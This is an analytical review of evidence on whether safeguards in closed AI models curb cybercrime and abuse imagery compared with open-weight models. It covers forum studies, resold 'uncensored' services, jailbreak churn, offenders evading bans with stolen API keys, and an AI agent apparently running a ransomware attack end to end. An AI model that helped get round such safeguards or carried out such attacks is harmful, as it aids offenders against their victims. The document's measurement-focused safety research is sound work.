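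Operators of websites that offer both kinds of model could reduce the problem by comparing what each customer asks of each model. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found, 71% also offered guarded or closed models, and the role-play service with 14,000 users included GPT-4 in its more expensive subscriptions. The comparison would be fair only if the operator assigned the models at random, because customers are likely to pick the uncensored model for requests that the others refuse.

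## Studies of cybercrime forums and markets

Anyone can download an uncensored model for free. If the safeguards on closed models seriously hinder crime, offenders should be moving to uncensored ones, and some should be discussing the move on cybercrime forums, where people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice. But until at least early 2026, researchers who read these forums mostly found that members used ChatGPT, Claude and other mainstream products and thought poorly of the models they could run themselves.

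### The Cambridge forum study

The most extensive study of these discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels. They kept every thread that contained a search term such as "GPT", "Claude" or "vibe coding" (writing software by telling an AI model what to make). After excluding threads that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they had 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

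The study sampled 300 threads at random from across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics into which a statistical model had sorted the threads. It used a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to pick out 2,603 more that seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The random samples were essential because a search for talk of AI hacking doesn't show how rare it is. The threads that gpt-oss-20b chose were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues write that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Across the whole sample, AI was mainly used for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money.

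Interest in "Dark AI", chatbots sold as unrestricted, came in waves and declined from early 2024. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about how these services might change hacking. The team found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used one to learn or to build working tools. People claiming to have developed one much-publicised service wrote that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

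From late 2024, members also grew frustrated with jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots. New ones were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Members began sharing jailbreaks for offline models instead. These keep working because no developer updates the model, but Hughes and colleagues describe offline models as slower, demanding on hardware and generally far less useful.

The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. The main change in 2026 was that many members adopted Claude for coding, as ordinary software companies were doing. They mostly used it for the routine software that an illegal business needs and seldom for malware. Jailbreaks became more elaborate as AI companies blocked the simpler ones. The team does not mention any move to offline models in its account of these months.

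### How much the safeguards were preventing

Hughes and colleagues see compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale. Their main evidence is that jailbreaks have become scarce and short-lived. They also point out that people sold AI-made nude images for about a dollar each in 2023, which few buyers would have paid if any mainstream generator made such pictures on request. Their conclusion is more credible because they are sceptical of AI companies and call it possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper.

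This evidence shows that safeguards make offenders spend more time and money. The evidence that they reduce crime is much weaker, because the same study found that novices gained little from AI even when it had no safeguards. Ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, and most cybercrime depends less on coding than on administration, marketing and getting the money out.

That favours the explanation that the main obstacles lie outside AI, at least for everyday cybercrime. But the unguarded models that novices tried were often very weak. The much-publicised service ran on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, so its users' failures don't show what they could have done with an unguarded version of a leading model.

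*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, also found little sign of AI in the later stages of a crime. It divided fraud into six stages and found most of the talk about AI in the one where people build up their capabilities. In the stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money, only eight of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI, the first of them 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Fraudsters may be less willing to describe these stages, but the pattern is a reason not to treat talk about AI as a measure of how often people go on to commit fraud with it.

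### What forum members think of local models

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also covered forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They read 163 threads from 21 forums, written between January and July 2025. In the 61 threads about legal AI tools, ChatGPT came up most often:

| Tool | Share of the 61 threads that mention it |
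|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.9% |
| Claude | 19.7% |
| Grok | 18.0% |
| Llama | 9.8% |
| Gemini | 9.8% |
| Mistral | 8.2% |

Offenders mentioned DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, which are families of open-weight models, so they clearly knew about such models. But a mention doesn't show that anyone ran the model locally, because DeepSeek also has an online chatbot. Forum members who favoured open-weight models liked their looser restrictions and the privacy of running them locally. Others dismissed them as toys, and one wrote that a home computer would never deliver "even 1%" of what the commercial models offer.

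Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found the same split half a year later. Forum members of all skill levels were trying uncensored models to avoid bans and keep their work private. They estimated that a good local set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and need three to twelve months of training, and they admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot". A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive", but still found commercial models useful despite their growing restrictions.

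Besides one seller's opinion, which is anecdotal, Check Point Research cites a test by the makers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while the makers marked the local models as "often broken". These complaints and tests all predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the open-weight models that narrowed the gap in hacking in the summer of 2026.

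### Criminal services that resell mainstream models

Offenders who don't want to run a model themselves can pay for a criminal AI service. Many of these services claim to have their own unrestricted model but pass customers' requests to a mainstream one. An underground toolkit called Xanthorox advertised itself as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the toolkit ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google shut down the accounts it could identify.

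ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* reached a similar conclusion about Xanthorox and three other services, WormGPT, Kriminal and DadGPT. The security company traced them to legitimate providers, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its general manager said the criminal AI market rents its AI rather than building it. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so some of the services may have been using open-weight models hosted on a company's servers. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, an article on the study by Dupont and his co-authors, also describes many criminal products as resold access to mainstream models. Buyers complained about quality and worried that sellers were logging what they typed.

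Other services do use open-weight models. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a service that claimed to offer hacking AI. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), the service ran on an ordinary Mistral model instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. The model summarised public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised virus-writing feature did not exist. About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

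These deceptions make it hard to compare misuse of open and closed models, because an offender may not know which kind they are using. A Xanthorox customer who said they were using a private, self-hosted model would have been using Gemini. John Snow had a similar problem in 1854, when many householders couldn't tell him which company supplied their water. He solved it by testing the water's salt content, which differed greatly between the two supplies. Forum researchers have no comparable test, so they depend on leaked code or an investigation by the model's provider.

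### Reports of a shift in mid-2026

Several security companies have since reported that offenders are moving to models they run themselves. Flashpoint makes the strongest claim in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June. It says offenders now have the skill to run unguarded models on their own machines and so have less need to ask for help or buy services on public forums. Flashpoint also counted more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes.

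If that is right, a lack of forum posts about local models could mean that offenders are using them quietly. It could also mean that few offenders use them, so it can't support the claim by itself. Flashpoint doesn't say how many offenders it saw running local models. Its total includes channels that it describes as full of spam and sales posts, whereas none of the AI topics in the Cambridge study ever exceeded 100 threads a month. Flashpoint also sells intelligence from closed criminal channels, which it advises companies to buy.

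ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* says that offenders still want the leading closed models for difficult work, but that their more lasting preference "appears to be shifting" to uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These models are less capable but more predictable, and no company can cut off access to them. The evidence is a handful of posts and some threads that rank uncensored models. ReliaQuest gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether such posts have become more common.

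The evidence from Sophos, another security company, is mixed. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum post from April 2026 that promoted a free security-testing assistant with a locally run model. It also describes sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and many members who doubted that AI was much use. In August the company found an advertisement for Luciferus, a subscription service that supposedly runs its own uncensored model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the service is built on Alibaba's Qwen. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware, it produced code, but Sophos did not run the code to see whether it worked.

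All of these companies sell protection against cybercrime, and so does Check Point, whose report supports the opposite conclusion. Their commercial interest is a reason to want numbers and a published method, though it doesn't make their findings false. The Cambridge study has both, and its data cover all six months of Flashpoint's report. Both could be right, because Flashpoint also monitors closed channels that CrimeBB doesn't cover. These reports establish at most that some offenders use local models and that sellers now see a market for them.

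### Offenders who do not post

The offenders who could do most with a local model are probably the least likely to write about it. Dupont and colleagues rated about a third of the threads they studied as showing high technical expertise, so skilled people do post, but the researchers warn that forum members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Check Point Research believes that capable offenders leave far fewer traces on open forums. It would not have discovered that AI wrote VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware, if the developer had not left working files exposed. The developer had used a commercial coding tool, so a skilled offender who stays silent is not necessarily using an open-weight model.

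Hughes and colleagues accept that some people may have found effective uses for AI and kept quiet about them. They argue that a real breakthrough would still show up on the forums because somebody would sell tools or lessons based on it, as happened with earlier criminal techniques. This is a good argument about methods that spread widely, but it doesn't apply to a small group that earns more by using a method than by selling it.

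Some posts on these forums come from police and security companies rather than offenders. Their undercover accounts need to join in to look convincing. Dupont and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the messages they read came from such accounts.

### What offenders' choices reveal

Economists often infer what people value from the choices they make, a method known as revealed preference. By this reasoning, if offenders keep using models with safeguards when models without them are free, the safeguards can't be hindering them much.

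This choice has two possible explanations. The safeguards may hardly hinder offenders, because the models answer most of their requests. Much of what forum members want from Claude is ordinary code, which no safeguard is meant to block. Alternatively, the safeguards may hinder offenders considerably, but the closed models are so much more capable that offenders still prefer them.

An offender's choice between an open-weight and a closed model says little by itself about how well the closed model's safeguards work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an uncensored open-weight model answers 80% of harmful requests and that 3% of its answers work, which gives 2.4 successes per 100 requests. If 10% of the closed model's answers work, an offender does better with the closed model as long as it answers more than 24% of requests. Without safeguards, the closed model would also answer 80%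 and give eight successes. An offender's decision to stay with it therefore shows only that its safeguards prevent less than 70% of those successes, which could mean 60% or none.

The choice becomes more informative as open-weight models improve:

| Share of the open-weight model's answers that work | Successes per 100 requests | Compliance rate above which offenders prefer the closed model | Most that its safeguards could be preventing |
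|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 | 24% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 8% | 6.4 | 64% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 80% | 0% |

Offenders preferred ChatGPT in 2025, but local models were weak then, so they could have preferred it even if its safeguards blocked most of their harmful requests. If they still prefer closed models for the same requests once open-weight models are about as good, the safeguards can't be hindering them much.

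The example leaves out drawbacks other than refusals. Running a good local model takes hardware and skill, which is a reason to use closed models regardless of their safeguards. People pay for Luciferus although they could download Qwen for free, so convenience matters to some of them. ThreatDown argues that privacy, by contrast, gives criminals a reason to choose free local models.

The argument also covers only people who still use AI. People who gave up after a few refusals and went back to ready-made scripts reveal no preference between models, yet the safeguards affected them most.

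### Prices, bans and switching

One way to separate the two readings is to see how much offenders pay to avoid safeguards. If refusals hardly bother them, an account with fewer restrictions should cost about the same as an ordinary one. The advertised prices vary widely:

| What was for sale | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's most expensive AI plan, officially $250 a month | $80 per account | Dupont and colleagues |
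| Accounts meant for vetted security teams | $140, later up to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| GhostGPT | About $50 a week | ThreatDown |
| A copy of WormGPT | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to about $47 on its website | Markovic |
| Services sold as hacking AI | $60 to $700 | Kommersant |

The most telling evidence concerns the accounts that AI companies give vetted security teams, which come with models that refuse fewer hacking requests. One forum member called such accounts the only stable option and wrote that even the smartest model was useless if its restrictions stayed in place. Another claimed to have paid $500 for one. Ordinary access, by contrast, sells at a discount, and one seller offered 80% off official prices. Offenders who pay extra for fewer refusals must find refusals a hindrance, which supports the view that they put up with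 safeguards to get more capable models.

But these are mostly asking prices, and ReliaQuest could not confirm that the seller had any accounts to deliver. Hughes and colleagues found that scams offering fake access to Claude increased markedly in 2026. Even genuine prices depend on more than safeguards. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes much of their business to researchers and students who can't afford official prices or live in countries that the AI companies don't serve. A fair test would compare the same model from the same seller in the same week, with and without its usual restrictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a similar test that tracks the price of AI-made nude images, which should rise when safeguards improve.

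Another measure of how well safeguards work is the time offenders lose to bans and failed jailbreaks. Dupont and colleagues found more discussion of how to get past safeguards (12.8% of the themes they recorded) than of how best to use commercial models for crime (8.8%). Check Point Research found forum members complaining that new jailbreaks are costly to develop because the accounts eventually get closed. But complaints don't show how much work is lost. An offender who replaces an account once a month in ten minutes is barely hindered, while one who has to do it every day might give up. Researchers could measure this by asking convicted offenders, or by finding out how long accounts stay active before a ban.

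The most informative evidence would be whether offenders switch to open-weight models as these catch up with closed ones. If offenders have been tolerating safeguards to get better models, they should switch first for the requests that closed models refuse. If safeguards hardly hinder them, they have little reason to switch except for price or privacy, which would lead them to switch for harmless coding as well. The Cambridge data end in July 2026, about a month after the release of GLM-5.2 and before that of GLM-5.3, which is too early to show such a change. Repeating the study with data from 2027, and recording which model people use for which task, would show whether the shift that ReliaQuest describes is real and whether refusals are driving it.

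## Company records and investigated attacks

AI companies' account records and the files that investigators recover after attacks show how some offenders used AI, not just what they said about it on forums. To compare open and closed models with this evidence, researchers need to establish which model, if any, contributed to a harmful act. This attribution is much easier for closed models, so the known cases over-represent them.

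### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to match each user's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 matches.

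This selection leaves out people who gave up after Claude refused a first request, because they would have left little to match to the catalogue, and people Anthropic never noticed, because it could not ban them. The study therefore mostly describes people who got far enough to leave a detailed record before Anthropic caught them. It can't show what share of would-be attackers the safeguards stopped.

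The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's bad intent was, how skilled they were and how they avoided detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the product was. Coding tools that can act on their own score highest.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences.

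Many risk formulas multiply such parts, but Guru and colleagues add them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to catch such people early. The score measures how worrying a case is, but it can't be used to predict whether an attack will succeed or to estimate successful misuse, which is zero if any necessary condition is missing.

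The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers do more, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Improvements in Claude could also have raised the scores even if the offenders hadn't changed, because part of the score depends on how much the model can help.

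Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 users, 69% had Claude help them develop tools, usually malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Anthropic could see the preparation because the requests passed through its service. If these users had written their malware with a model running on their own computers, their victims would have seen the finished malware but perhaps no sign of how it was made.

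The scores are based mainly on what people did with Anthropic's products. They can't show whether the same people also used other models, or what they did after the ban. Nobody could do a similar study of people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, because no company has their records.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those operations all used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says the stronger models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking. The lack of cases is some evidence that these safeguards work, since the same investigators were looking for misuse of every model. But Fable and Mythos were also newer, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so offenders had less opportunity to misuse them.

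### Offenders who use several models

Offenders often use more than one company's models, and each company sees only the activity on its own models. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Temp.HEX, a hacking group based in China, had used Gemini "and other AI tools" to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan. In May Google described an overlapping group that used software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group linked to China had tried a program that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts, so that losing one to a ban matters less.

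A count of cases can mislead when offenders use more than one model. Suppose an offender plans an attack with Claude, writes the malware with an uncensored open-weight model at home and translates the ransom note with Gemini. Anthropic and Google might each record a case, but nobody would record the use of the open-weight model, even though the offender used it for the most overtly harmful step. The count would show two cases for closed models and none for open ones.

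Some offenders, like the customers of Xanthorox, are wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

Providers can also know which model was used but attribute its use to the wrong person. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, getting all of their model access through keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that their requests blended in with the customers' own. Anthropic found that the hacktivist had got into at least 14 of 42 targets. It linked the campaign to a single person, but anyone simply counting accounts would have blamed the customers.

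### How investigators identified the model

The developer of the VoidLink malware left working files exposed, including planning documents. These showed that one person had used TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, to produce more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Check Point Research had first thought that a team had worked on the malware for months. The code followed the planning documents so closely that Check Point Research had little doubt about how the developer had made it. But it does not name the model behind the tool, and coding tools often offer models from several companies.

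Investigators had much better records of the hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren writes that OALABS Research, a security research group, received a copy of the hacker's working folder from a compromised computer he was using to launch attacks. The researchers learned his full name because he had edited his CV on that computer. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the folder held complete session logs, including his prompts and the models' reasoning.

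These logs leave little doubt about which models he used. Anthropic's account records might have been misleading, because he had copied Claude from a software developer's machine and kept other stolen copies in the same folder. A search for flagged requests would not have revealed much either, because the models had flagged so few of his.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* is based on a larger collection of hackers' AI chat logs, which the hackers had exposed by mistake. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), these hackers mostly used closed models. But the logs were the kind that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini leave on a user's computer, so anyone collecting them will mainly find people who use those tools. The collection is therefore weak evidence that hackers prefer closed models.

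Finding AI on an offender's server doesn't prove that it contributed to the crime. One Turkish-speaking operator in the Cisco Talos collection used AI throughout their server environment and mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once, but the recovered conversations don't directly link AI to the mining software. In another case, Cisco Talos recovered no conversations but found a French-speaking offender's instructions for an AI assistant and the tools the assistant had produced. These files showed that AI had contributed to thefts from dozens of systems, though Axios reports that the identity of the AI tool is undisclosed.

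When investigators have no files from the offender, they have to look for signs of AI in the attack itself. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an offender had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google based its conclusion on the code, which was full of tutorial-like explanations and included an invented severity score. It had high confidence that criminals had used AI and did not believe that the model was Gemini, but it could have been any other model, open or closed. Many models write code in a similar style, so style is much better evidence that an offender used AI than of which model they used.

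The same problem arises with JadePuffer, an operation that broke into a company's systems in June 2026, destroyed data and demanded a ransom. The security company Sysdig calls it the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Sysdig's Michael Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gives four reasons to think an AI agent was in control:

- The attack code contained comments explaining why the agent was taking each step.
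- After a failed login, the agent produced a working correction in 31 seconds, which Clark considers too fast for a person.
- The agent responded to text on the target in a way that required understanding it.
- The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is a standard example in developer documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

The fourth reason is weak, as Clark recognises. The address also belongs to a working wallet, so the operator may have supplied it. The other three are good evidence that an AI agent ran the attack, but they don't show which model it used. Sysdig also could not see the agent's instructions or settings.

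CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models, but the only detail it gives is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini on the victim's systems. Those keys don't identify the model running the agent, so the JadePuffer attack can't count as an open-model or a closed-model case.

Investigators can identify the model that some malware uses, because the malware has to contact the model's service while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends requests to a specific version of Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to PromptSpy.

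A similar trace identified an open-weight model in July 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that malware called LameHug sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. The attack is confirmed to have used an open-weight model, but the attackers used a hosted copy, so the malware had to include the model's name and address. If they had instead written the malware with the same model on their own computers, it would not have contained this trace.

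A newer case in the Cisco Talos collection probably involved an open-weight model too. A Spanish-speaking offender looked for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model resisted, and after a long time trying to persuade it, the offender switched to an uncensored one, which quickly did the work. The offender's agent later copied the database of an app with more than 1,300 users. Cisco Talos doesn't name the uncensored model or report where it ran.

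### Why cases with closed models are easier to find

In the attacks below, investigators could name the model only when it ran through a company's service.

| Attack | Main evidence of AI | What investigators identified |
|---|---|---|
| VoidLink | Planning documents left exposed | A commercial coding tool, but no model |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | Session logs from a compromised computer | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
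| Hacktivist campaign | Anthropic's records | Claude |
| Zero-day reported by Google | Style of the code | AI use, but no model |
| JadePuffer | Comments in the code and speed of corrections | An AI agent, but no model |
| PromptSpy | Requests sent by the malware | A version of Gemini |
| LameHug | Requests sent by the malware | Qwen2.5-Coder, hosted by Hugging Face |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | Files from the offender's AI agent | An uncensored model, not named |

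Developers of closed models can search their logs for misuse, but no provider has logs of a model run on a private machine. The software on that machine may save a log, whichever model it uses, but investigators have to get hold of the machine to read it. OALABS and Cisco Talos had logs to study because the offenders were careless. Offenders who choose a local model for privacy are probably more careful than most, which would make their cases even harder to find.

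Hosted open-weight models fall in between, because an offender can choose a host that keeps few logs or ignores complaints.

Some of the imbalance in known cases is probably real. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*) that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-source models require a lot of expertise and computing power. Most of what researchers have read on cybercrime forums is consistent with this. But forum posts and known cases could both miss the same people, those who run models locally and don't discuss it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

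### Correcting for unequal detection

If researchers knew what share of cases investigators detect, they could correct the count:

actual cases = cases seen ÷ share detected

In an invented example, investigators have detected 90 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open-weight ones. If they detect 60% of the closed cases and 5% of the open ones, the true totals are 90 ÷ 0.60 = 150 and 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Open-weight models then account for 10% of the detected cases but 57% of all cases.

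Detection rates could differ this much just because closed developers monitor their services. Suppose that outside investigators find 5% of cases, whether they involve open or closed models, and that closed developers independently find 58% of the cases on their own services. Together they would miss 0.95 × 0.42, or about 40%, of the closed-model cases. About 60% of those cases would therefore be detected, compared with 5% of the open-model cases.

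Nobody knows the real rates, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Closed cases detected | Open cases detected | Actual closed cases | Actual open cases | Open share of actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 150 | 17 | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 60% | 10% | 150 | 100 | 40% |
| 60% | 5% | 150 | 200 | 57% |
| 60% | 2% | 150 | 500 | 77% |
| 30% | 5% | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 100 | 200 | 67% |

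When investigators have found 90 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, the actual numbers are equal if investigators were nine times as likely to detect a closed-model case. This would be true, for example, if they detected 60% of closed-model cases and 6.7% of open-model cases. Small errors in the detection rate change the estimated number of cases most when the rate is low. Lowering the assumed rate for open-model cases from 10% to 2% raises the estimate from 100 to 500.

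Chance adds more uncertainty because ten is a small number. Even if the detection rate were exactly 5%, seeing ten cases would be consistent with about 100 to 370 actual ones. If investigators had seen no open cases, the formula would give zero at any detection rate, even though 58 actual cases would have about a 5% chance of all going unseen at a 5% detection rate.

The count also leaves out attacks such as JadePuffer, in which investigators recognise AI but can't identify the model. Suppose there were 20 of these in addition to the 100 identified cases. If all 20 involved open-weight models, the open-weight share would be 25% instead of 10%. Attacks without an identified model probably involve open-weight models more often than attacks with an identified one, because developers of closed models can search their own logs and developers of open-weight models usually can't.

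Researchers could estimate how much misuse closed developers detect by comparing investigators' lists of offenders with the developers' lists of banned users. If investigators recovered files from 50 offenders who had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 30 of them for the same activity, its estimated detection rate would be about 60%. The true rate would probably be lower, since careless offenders are easier for both investigators and Anthropic to find. The method doesn't work for models run on private machines, because no provider has a list of banned users.

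A better approach would be to start from offenders' computers instead of providers' records. Police could search every computer they seize in ordinary cybercrime cases for traces of both closed services and local models. The comparison would then not depend on providers' logs, which don't exist for local models, though it would still miss offenders who encrypt or wipe their machines. Researchers would have to adjust even an accurate count for the number of ill-intentioned users and the models' capability.

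### What a ban proves

When a company bans an account for breaking its rules, that doesn't prove it prevented a crime, because the user may already have what they need or may carry on with another model.

One offender in the Cisco Talos collection used AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android TVs. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool. A ban at that point would have left the offender with the tool but without help repairing and improving it, which they needed because they understood little of the code.

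Banned offenders can also return. After Anthropic banned a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted roughly fifty organisations, it added monitoring to detect and ban related activity. Another offender tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. Protecting that model did not stop the attacks, because the offender had stolen keys to several companies' models and used them to continue. A later campaign from the same servers hit about thirty AI companies in four days.

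Refusals can reduce harm even when the offender continues. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist continued the propaganda but attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

When offenders return, the benefit of a ban depends on how long it delays them, so the number of bans alone doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. Suppose each of the 832 banned users had been carrying out two attacks a month. If they took two weeks to resume, the bans would have prevented about one attack each, or about 832 in total. If they resumed within an hour, the bans would have prevented only about two attacks in total.

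A company could measure this by comparing users just above its threshold for a ban with users just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the ban, so any difference in later attacks would probably be due to it. Anthropic already shares technical details of offenders' operations with governments and other companies, and these recipients could report when the same servers appear in new attacks. Offenders who switch to a model on their own computers still have to connect to their victims, so the reports would catch some attacks that no AI company can see. The reports would miss offenders who change servers, and a ban may prompt them to do so, which would make bans look more effective than they are.

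## Counts of abusive images from open and closed generators

Nonconsensual sexual images are the easiest kind of AI misuse to count, because there are millions of them and many are public. Models can make realistic ones, and little besides safeguards prevents people from doing so. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed AI-made images of child abuse on a dark-web forum in 2024 and judged 90% realistic enough for UK law to treat them like photographs. If safeguards prevent any kind of misuse, their effect should be visible in counts of these images.

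### Abuse videos in 2024 and 2025

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, is one of the few organisations in the world legally permitted to search for them. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, its analysts identified 13 realistic AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported 1,286 videos in the first six months of 2025, which leaves 2,157 for the second half. Developers released several open-weight video generators that year, and the foundation reports that offenders began using them immediately.

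This is roughly what the safeguards explanation predicts. Companies were already selling closed video generators in 2024, when such videos were very rare, and the videos multiplied once people could run a generator without a company monitoring them. But both open and closed video generators improved during 2025, and the foundation doesn't publish counts by model. The timing fits the release of open-weight models but doesn't show that those models made the videos. The foundation says only that they may have contributed to the rise.

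It also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts search and on what the public reports. If analysts had spent more of 2025 on sites that specialise in video, they would have found more videos even if offenders had made no more than before. A change in searching is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it could easily alter its size. The 2025 figure is 265 times the 2024 one, but it would have been 132 times if analysts had found just 13 more videos in 2024. AI-made videos were 5.4% of the 63,682 criminal videos reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, which is a better guide to scale.

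### The fall in still images

The foundation counted 15,036 realistic AI-made images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025. Subtracting the videos shows that still images fell:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
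| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

The 2025 figure for still images matches the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figure is slightly less certain because *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, where the foundation first published its 2024 data, gives a total of 7,063 instead of 7,007. That would mean 7,050 still images. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes the 2025 total as a 14% increase, which also fits 7,063 better. Still images fell by about a third with either total. The foundation also gave a 2024 figure of 7,644, but that includes 581 cartoons and other unrealistic images.

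The foundation suggests that offenders may have moved from still images to video. Its analysts say they have seen this shift, but they don't record it. If the foundation is right, offenders changed what they make even though the total barely changed, and the total is a poor measure of how much open-weight video generators added to the harm.

The way analysts count could also have produced the fall. A report can cover a page with many images, and the average report contained 36 still images in 2024 but nine in 2025. A few large collections could have inflated the 2024 figure. Analysts also label an image as AI-made only when they can tell from its source or its metadata (information stored in the file). As AI-made images become harder to tell from photographs, analysts may count more of them as ordinary abuse images, so the recorded number could fall even as more are made.

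Newer figures make a lasting move away from still images unlikely. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The foundation's own figure for 2025 is 4,586, but the difference is too small to matter. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) confirms that the new figures cover only still images and adds that video has been growing too, so offenders seem to have started making video without giving up still images.

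Reports from victims don't depend on where analysts search. Children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may not involve AI, and reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service. Still, reports came in about twice as fast as in 2025, which supports the view that the problem is growing.

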